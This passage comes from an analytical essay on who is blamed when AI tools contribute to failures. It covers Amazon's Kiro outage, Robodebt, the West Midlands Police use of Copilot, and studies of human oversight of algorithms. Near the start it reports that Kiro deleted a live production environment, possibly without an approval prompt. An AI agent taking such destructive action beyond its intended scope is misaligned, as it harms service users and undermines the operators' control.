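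According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". But a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was not denying that it happened.

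Much of this defence is persuasive. The outage was small, and access permissions were the right thing to fix, because narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whether it came from an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer. Amazon also doesn't always blame users. It attributed a much more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, to a bug in its automation software.

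### What the explanation leaves out

The agent may have made a difference even if another tool could have caused the same outage. Gizmodo pointed out that a person could have made this error, but an AI agent did. It also matters how often each of them makes it. To use invented figures, suppose engineers at a company do 100,000 repair jobs a year with access rights that are too broad. If a person working by hand deletes a live environment once in 50,000 jobs and an agent does so once in 5,000, the same misconfiguration will cause two outages a year without agents and 20 with them. Amazon's remark that it had seen no higher rate of mistakes answers this objection directly, but Amazon gave no numbers to support it.

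"User error" is also vague about who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up its permissions. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known, and the mistake would belong to whoever granted them or failed to check them.

Amazon's account doesn't explain what happened to the approval prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion, in which case carelessness is a plausible charge if the prompt made the consequences clear. Somebody may have switched off prompts for such commands, and it would matter whether that was the engineer's choice or the team's standard set-up. Or Kiro may have deleted the environment without triggering a prompt, which would be a weakness in the product. AWS told reporters that "Kiro puts developers in control" and requests authorisation "before taking any action", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused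 Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. This claim is too broad, because Kiro could change files on Autopilot without asking, according to its July 2025 documentation.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems. A new safeguard isn't an admission of earlier negligence, and companies would have less reason to improve if everyone treated it as one. But only leaders could impose such a rule, because an engineer who asks a colleague to check a change can't make everyone else do the same. If the Financial Times is right that a second approval was normally required, somebody had also allowed an exception for these changes or failed to notice one.

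In November 2025, weeks before the outage, Amazon senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell signed a memo making Kiro the company's "recommended AI-native development tool", according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engadget reports that leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and closely tracked adoption. This goal partly supports Amazon's "coincidence" defence, because if most developers use AI every week, it will be involved in many outages that it did not cause. But it also means that the agent's presence resulted from company policy and not just one engineer's preference.

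Unlike the NaviHealth target, which directly discouraged overrides, the goal did not require anyone to skip a review. No report so far has shown that the engineers involved in the December outage used Kiro to meet the goal. Evidence of pressure is better for the following spring, when some employees ran agents on pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, an internal leaderboard of AI use. Amazon had told staff that their usage would not affect performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several believed managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

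Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was a trial version that only some employees used, and that Amazon discourages measuring developers' productivity by how much AI they use. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Even if nobody cheats, an engineer gets no credit towards a usage target for deciding that a job is too risky for an agent.

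### Vendor, employer and customer in one company

The *Security considerations* page in Kiro's documentation, updated in June 2026, warns that the agent could delete resources in live systems and tells users not to switch off confirmation prompts there. It also states, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." A corporate customer can at least contest such terms. It can demand better defaults, buy another product or publish its own account of what went wrong.

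In the December outage, Amazon had built the agent and chosen its default settings, but it also employed the engineers, controlled their access rights and ran the service that failed. Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error", may clear Kiro as a product, but it doesn't clear Amazon, because the user was an Amazon employee with permissions on an Amazon system.

Amazon also had a commercial reason to defend Kiro, which it sells by subscription. An outside customer might have contradicted the company's account openly, whereas the employees who contradicted it would not give their names. But Amazon could change the product, the permissions and the working rules without negotiating with anyone, and it had introduced the peer review requirement by February.

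No report so far has named the engineers or mentioned any disciplinary action. Calling the outage "user error" protects the technology's reputation, as Elish describes, but is not known to have harmed any particular person. The outage is therefore a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than a case where an operator loses a job or is prosecuted.

### The briefing note on AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, the dispute spread to Amazon's retail business. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one in which shoppers could not check out for about six hours. Treadwell, who had signed the Kiro memo, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the failures.

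The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other things. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the factors. This wording attributed part of the problem to missing safeguards, which are the responsibility of leaders. According to Roytburg, somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

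Treadwell also wrote that someone more senior must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder described this as a new requirement on top of Amazon's existing code reviews.

Amazon disputed most of the story. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this a user error but acknowledged that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. It had not made that concession in its February statement.

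The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell's sentence could describe a new rule, a plan or an existing practice, so the denial doesn't settle whether senior engineers were signing off these changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. If that rule applied to every change, with or without AI, it would be compatible with Amazon's denial.

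### Whether sign-off gives the reviewer control

Senior engineers are better placed than most people who have to check an algorithm's output, because they understand the code and can reject a change before it goes live. If the review is careful, it gives them real control, and it would be fair to hold them partly responsible for a fault they should have caught.

But sign-off on code might not have stopped either incident Amazon has acknowledged. The Financial Times reported that in December the agent acted on a live system, so a reviewer would have had to approve the action itself, not just finished code. The later peer review rule for production access is better suited to this. In March, a reviewer could have helped only if following an AI tool's advice counted as an "AI-assisted change", and only if the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date or checked it.

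The volume of changes is the larger problem. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six colleagues who each produce two changes a day. At 30 minutes per change, the reviews take six hours. If AI doubles the colleagues' output, the same six hours allow 15 minutes per change. If job cuts then leave the engineer reviewing the work of ten colleagues, the time falls to nine minutes. The engineer has the same formal authority throughout, but is much more likely to miss a subtle fault in nine minutes than in 30.

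Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. Even if it is right, urgent incidents and reviews may take up the same senior engineers' time. More reviewing also leaves these engineers less time to write code, which keeps up the skills they need for reviewing, so Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to them too.

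*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, mentions Amazon's reported sign-off and warns that people who make the final decision may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. It cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where AI raised productivity but also brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". A reviewer with these problems would still have signed every change, and an inquiry after an outage could find the signature much more easily than evidence of the workload.

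Amazon could find out which kind of sign-off it has. It would need to know how many changes each reviewer handles, how long they spend on each one, and whether refusing a change counts against them when a deadline slips. A low refusal rate would prove little, because the code might be good. A better test would be to add known faults to the review queue without warning, while reviewers have their usual workload, and count how many they catch. If reviewers missed most of the faults, Amazon would have to give them fewer changes to review or restrict what the agents can do.

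## Two cases in which leaders answered: Robodebt and West Midlands Police

Amazon investigated its outages itself and chose what to publish. By contrast, outside investigators examined two failures by public bodies in Australia and England, reading internal records and questioning the people in charge. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used a faulty calculation to claim debts from welfare recipients. West Midlands Police used false information, some of it from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to support a ban on visiting football fans. Both investigations led to findings against senior people, so blame does not always stop at the frontline user. Most of the consequences, however, were late or mild.

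### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records show earnings over a year. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared while on benefits, the system calculated a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. Suppose also, using invented rules simpler than the real ones, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to the full A$550, but an income of A$1,000 would reduce that to A$100 (550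 − 0.5 × 900). The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, when the person owes nothing.

The tax record and the arithmetic in this example are accurate. The mistake is to assume steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year are especially unlikely to have. An annual total can be a reason to check a file, but only payslips or similar records can show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

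Before Robodebt, the department's compliance officers did much of this checking. When the records did not match, officers could ask the recipient or the employer for details before raising a debt. The new system largely removed that step. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, and if they did not, the system used the average. In 2017 the welfare agency Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

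This makes Robodebt an unusual test of Green's argument. He warns about agencies that add officials as a safeguard and then blame them, but here the agency had removed most of the officials. In many cases no employee had approved the debt, so an inquiry could not trace the approval to anyone. Welfare recipients were the first to take the blame for the system's errors, since they had to prove that they had not been overpaid.

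Some of the remaining staff saw what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told a later public inquiry that she had written to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017 because she was concerned that the system was raising debts people did not owe. The scheme ran for more than two years after she wrote. Like the case managers at NaviHealth, Taylor could recognise a bad result but had no power to change the process that produced it.

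Ministers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings about Robodebt from public servants, victims and legal experts, according to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government had replaced theirs. The statement puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020.

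### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission is a government-appointed public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents but cannot convict or dismiss anyone. Commissioner Catherine Holmes published her report on Robodebt in July 2023. The Goulburn Post reported that she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and said it had made many people feel like criminals.

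Robodebt also lost money. The government had expected it to save A$4.7 billion, according to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). It saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In 2020 the government also reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

Public servants had devised the scheme, but Holmes blamed the government for a culture in which they felt pressure to find savings and "crack down" on welfare recipients, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. She did not attribute what happened to a software fault or careless junior staff. She criticised several ministers by name, saying that Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism of the scheme and that Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had on whether the scheme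 was lawful. Holmes also rejected part of the evidence of Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. Morrison said he "completely" rejected each finding critical of him, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

Most of these findings concern decisions that nobody would discover by examining a single debt. An inquiry into de Somerville's file could have shown that the amount was wrong, but not who proposed averaging, whether anyone asked if it was legal, or what ministers did when the complaints arrived. Holmes could trace those decisions because she had the authority to examine the scheme's whole history.

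### From findings to penalties

Holmes could only refer people to other bodies, so the consequences depended on those bodies' powers. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the code of conduct for government employees, reported that twelve current and former officials had broken the code 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). It named two former department heads, Campbell and Renee Leon.

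Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches. They included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that prevented staff from properly raising problems, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. A department can demote, fine or dismiss only current employees, and Campbell had resigned in 2023, so her penalty was mainly the public finding.

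Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It said that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, according to Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. A review by Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, led it to reopen the matter, and it began investigating in April 2025, according to Ground News' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*.

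On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing a submission to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It made no recommendations because it considered the reforms that followed the Royal Commission sufficient, and it will not refer its findings to prosecutors, according to the Kyabram Free Press's *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*.

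Both corruption findings were for deceiving other officials, not for raising debts that people did not owe or for carrying on after warnings. Withnell's deception was closer to the harm because it affected what Cabinet would read about the scheme at the outset, whereas Wilson's came when the scheme was already running. The Commission had to decide whether six people had been corrupt at particular moments, and a leader can do enormous damage through indifference or poor judgement without being corrupt. The Greens, a left-wing party, called the outcome "a slap on the wrist", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

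Morrison's case shows how responsibility can also move downwards from a minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* says Holmes had referred him for allowing Cabinet to be misled. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In effect, he had approved an output that others prepared and could not see what was missing from it. Many frontline users could offer the same defence. It is a fair answer to a charge of corruption, which requires more than a mistake, but a minister has a weaker claim to it when the charge is carelessness, because he can ask the department's lawyers whether a scheme is legal, while the clerk with 200 files a day has neither the time nor anyone to ask.

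### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. Three weeks earlier, a safety advisory group had decided that no Maccabi fans should receive tickets. Such groups bring together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at large events, and this one relied mainly on West Midlands Police. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the ban, and the police supplied a written report. In it, they stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had never played each other.

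In a letter to MPs, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), traced how the match got there. In large English police operations, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander plans how to carry it out. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, who put the match in his plan. The intelligence manager presented the match at the first gold meeting on 17 September, and it then went into the report for the safety advisory group, dated 23 October.

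Nobody caught the error in seven weeks, though it would have been easy to catch. Police who expect trouble from visiting fans normally want to know how those fans behaved last time, and Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that he would have expected the force to ask London's Metropolitan Police about the match. A phone call would have revealed that the match never took place. But the claim came from an intelligence manager, so a commander who read it had some reason to think that a specialist had checked it.

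The force had a procedure for checking such material and did not follow it. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary that some of the information in the police report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it, most of which exaggerated the violence of Maccabi fans at a match in Amsterdam in November 2024. According to the police report, for instance, fans had thrown innocent members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

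Cooke's explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports a view one already holds. This differs from automation bias in that the officers would probably have believed a convenient claim from a person just as readily. A better warning on Copilot's answers might have prevented the invented match, but not the exaggerations that came from other sources.

It is harder to say whether Copilot contributed to the ban. The group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report with the invented West Ham match, and the police had not mentioned that match in their earlier oral briefings. Guildford told MPs that the mistake had "no material impact" on the report. But some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise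 policing. The gold commander's letter of 10 October, which the group received before it decided, included information from an AI search. The events in Amsterdam had turned the force against admitting the fans, so Copilot may have contributed more to the ban than the attention to one fictitious match suggests.

### What the chief constable told MPs

Guildford gave evidence twice. According to the UK Parliament transcript, on 1 December he conceded that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong" and said he had been told that it came from "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, he answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search.

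By then, people inside the force knew about Copilot. Guildford says he learned of it on 9 January, and he soon wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise. He maintained that he had honestly believed his evidence, based on the advice he had received. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because officers had not told him. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since an MP had asked him directly about AI five weeks before he gave the second wrong answer.

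Guildford accepted an answer that somebody gave him and repeated it with confidence without looking at the evidence for it. Critics say something similar about frontline users who trust an algorithm. Unlike those users, he had weeks to prepare and could order anyone in the force to show him where the claim came from.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Cooke sent his findings to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on 14 January 2026, and she said she had lost confidence in Guildford. Only Simon Foster, the area's elected police and crime commissioner, could dismiss Guildford, and he did not. The committee found that Foster had appeared to put defending Guildford above holding him to account until further information made this untenable.

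Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January. He blamed a "political and media frenzy" and was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*. Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that he also received almost £60,000 on leaving. Losing the top job in a large police force is a real penalty, but he kept the money that a dismissal might have put at risk.

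On 26 August 2026, after Guildford had retired, the IOPC, the independent body that investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, the most serious category. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report, so he may have to answer for the advice itself as well as for what he told MPs about it. The senior officer had a lead role in compiling the report and allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct.

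The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. There is a case for holding this person partly responsible. The committee's chair told the Commons that the force had not authorised the use of AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Checking a football result takes less than a minute, and research was the person's job. But the staff member did not write the final report or decide to bypass the intelligence structure. If this employee were dismissed while the officers above kept their jobs or pensions, the outcome would look more like Elish's moral crumple zone than it does now. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

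Microsoft has faced no known consequence. Neither Cooke's letter nor the IOPC's announcement criticises the company. Cooke and the IOPC have no power over it, because their role is to examine the police. They could establish who should have checked Copilot's answer, but not whether Microsoft should have made such an error less likely or easier to notice. So even investigations that examine an organisation's leaders can leave out the vendor.

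### What pushed responsibility upward

In both cases, leaders had to answer largely because investigators had access to internal records. Cooke's inspectors examined about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. One interviewee contradicted the chief constable and told them that the West Ham match was "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that the system had generated. The inspectors also used recordings of the safety group's meetings to separate what police had said before the ban from what they wrote later. In Australia, the anti-corruption investigators obtained documents under statutory notices and evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The police chiefs in Detroit and Fargo, by contrast, could blame their detectives before any outside inquiry had tested the chiefs' explanations.

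Records would not have been enough unless somebody had a duty that the records could show they had neglected. Australia's code of conduct applies to department heads as well as their staff, and England's standards of professional behaviour apply to chief constables. Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* reports that when an MP asked who had signed off the police recommendation, Mahmood replied that the final decision was the chief constable's. Uber, by contrast, had few specific duties under Arizona law that a prosecutor could cite.

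Such duties also affect what leaders answer for. Investigators can prove fairly easily that a statement was false by comparing it with an email or a recording. To prove that a leader chose a bad system or failed to supervise it, they must show what a reasonable leader would have done. This may be why Guildford's evidence about Copilot attracted so much attention, and why both corruption findings over Robodebt concern misleading statements.

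Political pressure largely explains the difference in speed. The prime minister called the ban on Maccabi fans "the wrong decision" on the day it was announced, and Guildford left his post exactly three months later. Robodebt's victims, mostly people with little money or influence, waited about eight years from the start of the scheme for the Royal Commission's report and nearly eleven for the corruption findings.

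Political pressure of this kind is an unreliable guide to who is at fault. Ministers opposed the ban before anyone found an error in the police report, and a chief constable whose mistakes supported a decision they liked might have kept his job. Cooke and the committee both accepted that the match carried a high risk of disorder, and neither found evidence that antisemitism motivated the police. Cooke's findings justify serious criticism of the force, but they do not show that Guildford would have had to leave without the political row.

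The Robodebt inquiry depended on politics even more directly. The Labor Party promised a Royal Commission before it won the 2022 election, and the ministers Holmes examined belonged to the government it defeated. If that government had won again, any Royal Commission would have needed it to appoint an inquiry into its own ministers, and most of the documents showing how they and their officials made their decisions might have stayed inside the departments.

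## Experiments on catching errors and on assigning blame

Every case so far, including Robodebt and the football ban, became public because something had gone wrong. Such cases can't show how often frontline users catch an algorithm's mistakes before anyone notices, or whether people are generally too quick to blame those users. Researchers have studied both questions with experiments, agency records and surveys. Their results support Green's claim that people often check algorithms badly, but staff in one American county did much better than his argument would predict. There is less evidence on blame, and most of it comes from people's reactions to invented stories.

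### Overriding a risk score

Green based part of his argument on his own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied the decision whether to release a defendant until trial. Many American courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The researchers recruited 554 people online, rather than judges, and asked each to predict this risk for 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether they had missed court or been arrested again. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see an algorithm's prediction as well, and everyone earned a bonus for accuracy.

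Seeing the algorithm's predictions helped participants. With a predicted risk of 50% as the cut-off, participants without the algorithm wrongly classed 17.7% of the law-abiding defendants as likely violators, and participants with it 14.8%. The algorithm alone wrongly classed only 10.1%, so people would have done better to copy it every time. Participants who saw its predictions copied them 41% of the time, and their changes tended to make the predictions less accurate. Only 24% of these participants outperformed the algorithm.

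The participants deferred too little to the algorithm, so this is not automation bias. They also couldn't tell when to defer. The more confident they were in their predictions, the worse they did, and their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy had no clear relation to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. They raised the risk above the algorithm's figure in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this difference came from their reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already counted.

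Participants in that experiment never learned how the defendants had behaved, so they had little basis for judging anyone's accuracy. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested some possible remedies in a larger experiment, with 1,156 people predicting defendants' behaviour and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. Some participants saw an explanation of each prediction, some learned the true outcome after every case, and some had to commit to their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Estimating first worked best in both settings. Learning the outcomes, which resembles training, was the only version in which people did not reliably predict better than those working without the algorithm. None of the versions led people to rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate.

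The scores show how hard the task was. The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Predicting 50% for a defendant who then commits no violation therefore scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Participants averaged 0.768 on the defendants, and the algorithm averaged 0.803. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, which is better than the average participant and not far below the algorithm.

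The design gave people almost no chance to improve on the algorithm. Each profile contained the facts that the algorithm had used and, for defendants, their race and gender. People could usefully override the algorithm only by weighing the same facts better than a statistical model, which they are rarely good at. A judge also hears from lawyers and the defendant, and these experiments can't show how well a judge would use that extra information.

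### Live facial recognition in London

Police officers in London made the opposite mistake by trusting facial recognition software too much. Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. When the software flagged a match, officers compared the two images and decided whether it was credible. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

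Officers accepted 26 of the 42 matches analysed and rejected 16. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had identified 8 of them correctly and 14 incorrectly. Officers had therefore judged 62% of the 42 matches credible, but only 19% were confirmed correct.

The true ratio may be lower because nobody identified the four people who got away. If all four were on the watchlist, 12 of the 42 matches were correct, and officers accepted about twice as many matches as were correct. If the 16 matches they rejected were all wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, which reduced wrongful stops. Most of the people they stopped were still the wrong people.

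The officers had to decide before the person walked out of reach. Like the security consultant in Detroit, they were mostly repeating the software's comparison of two faces. Fussey and Murray also noticed a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone.

The software has improved a great deal since then. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, and 962 arrests, in the year to September 2025. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. These are the force's own figures, but they suggest the 2019 results no longer describe the technology. They don't show that officers have become better at spotting a false match, and rarer errors can make users more complacent.

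### Allegheny County's call screeners

The best evidence that frontline users can catch an algorithm's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, an algorithm has used county records to score reports from 1 to 20 on how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

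For a time, a glitch fed the algorithm some wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these scores with corrected ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The screen did not mark the wrong scores, so the screeners must have noticed when a score did not fit what they knew about the family.

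This result is strong evidence against the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, because it involves trained staff, real decisions and errors that no researcher had planted. But it shows only that screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and they still followed some wrong scores. Errors from a glitch may also be unusually easy to spot. A low score looks odd for a family with a long history of serious reports, but an algorithm that works as designed can be slightly wrong about thousands of families without any of their scores looking odd.

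Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same agency in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limits. For example, the score did not account for what the caller had alleged.

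The online participants in Green and Chen's experiment had widened racial differences, whereas the screeners narrowed them. The smaller gap does not prove that the screeners made better decisions, since wrongly dismissing a report can leave a child in danger, and the researchers' findings on accuracy were more mixed.

### Why the screeners did better

The most plausible explanation is that screeners have information the algorithm lacks. An Allegheny screener hears the allegation and can ask the caller questions, so a score that conflicts with the call is a reason to look again. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than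 the system, the combination tended to beat both. People are more likely to be better than the system when they have information it lacks.

Time and authority matter too. Screeners had more time than people who must decide while a suspect walks past a camera. They could override most scores on their own and the rest with a supervisor's approval. NaviHealth's case managers also had outside information, but much less freedom to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn against giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

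No study has varied information, time and authority separately for the same task, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Frequent overrides are poor evidence of good oversight. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every decision on release before trial. Green and Chen report that the assessment recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Judges had outside information and full authority, and they overrode most of the recommendations. It is hard to tell how many of these overrides were right, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released.

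### When an employer calls its AI an employee

Managers increasingly check drafts written by AI, and how an employer describes the AI may affect how well they do it. In a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in each field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool, some that the author was an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

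Whether the AI was described as a "tool" or an "AI employee" made no detectable difference on average. But among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the score for review quality was 16% lower with the "AI employee" label (about 0.37) than with the "tool" label (0.44). In the researchers' wider survey, 23% of managers said their organisations list AI agents this way.

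The score, known as F1, rises when people find more errors and falls when they raise more false alarms. Suppose a document has ten errors, and a manager flags eight passages, four of which are real errors. Half of the flags are right and the manager has found 40% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 0.44. With the same number of flags, a score of 0.37 would mean finding about 3.3 errors instead of four. The label therefore had a modest effect, and the managers missed many errors under either label.

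It also changed whom they considered accountable. Managers in this group assigned themselves 51% of the accountability for the documents when the AI was presented as a tool, but only about 42% when it was presented as an employee. The AI's share rose from 19% to about 27%. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", they might think Steve had made it.

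Managers who read about an AI employee were also more likely to ask for a further review (72% compared with 50%), even though they lost money if the review turned out to be unnecessary. Asking for help may have been sensible, since they had checked the documents less well. In a real company, though, the extra requests could add to the problem of many hands.

These results need confirmation. If the subgroup was about as common in the experiment as in the survey, it contained roughly 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. An effect that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample is more likely to be a fluke. The researchers also did not decide which organisations put AI on their charts, so something else about these organisations could explain the difference. The managers' own use of AI, the industry and the size of the firm did not explain it.

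The experiment extends Green and Chen's findings to professionals doing familiar work. It also suggests that how well people check a system depends partly on how leaders present it, which frontline users do not control.

### Blame when a driver and a car both err

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame the human too much, which is a separate question from whether the human could have done better. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and the researchers varied which was a person and which was a machine.

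In some stories, only one driver made a mistake, for example when the driver in charge was steering safely and the other took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers were at fault because the one in charge headed towards the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human.

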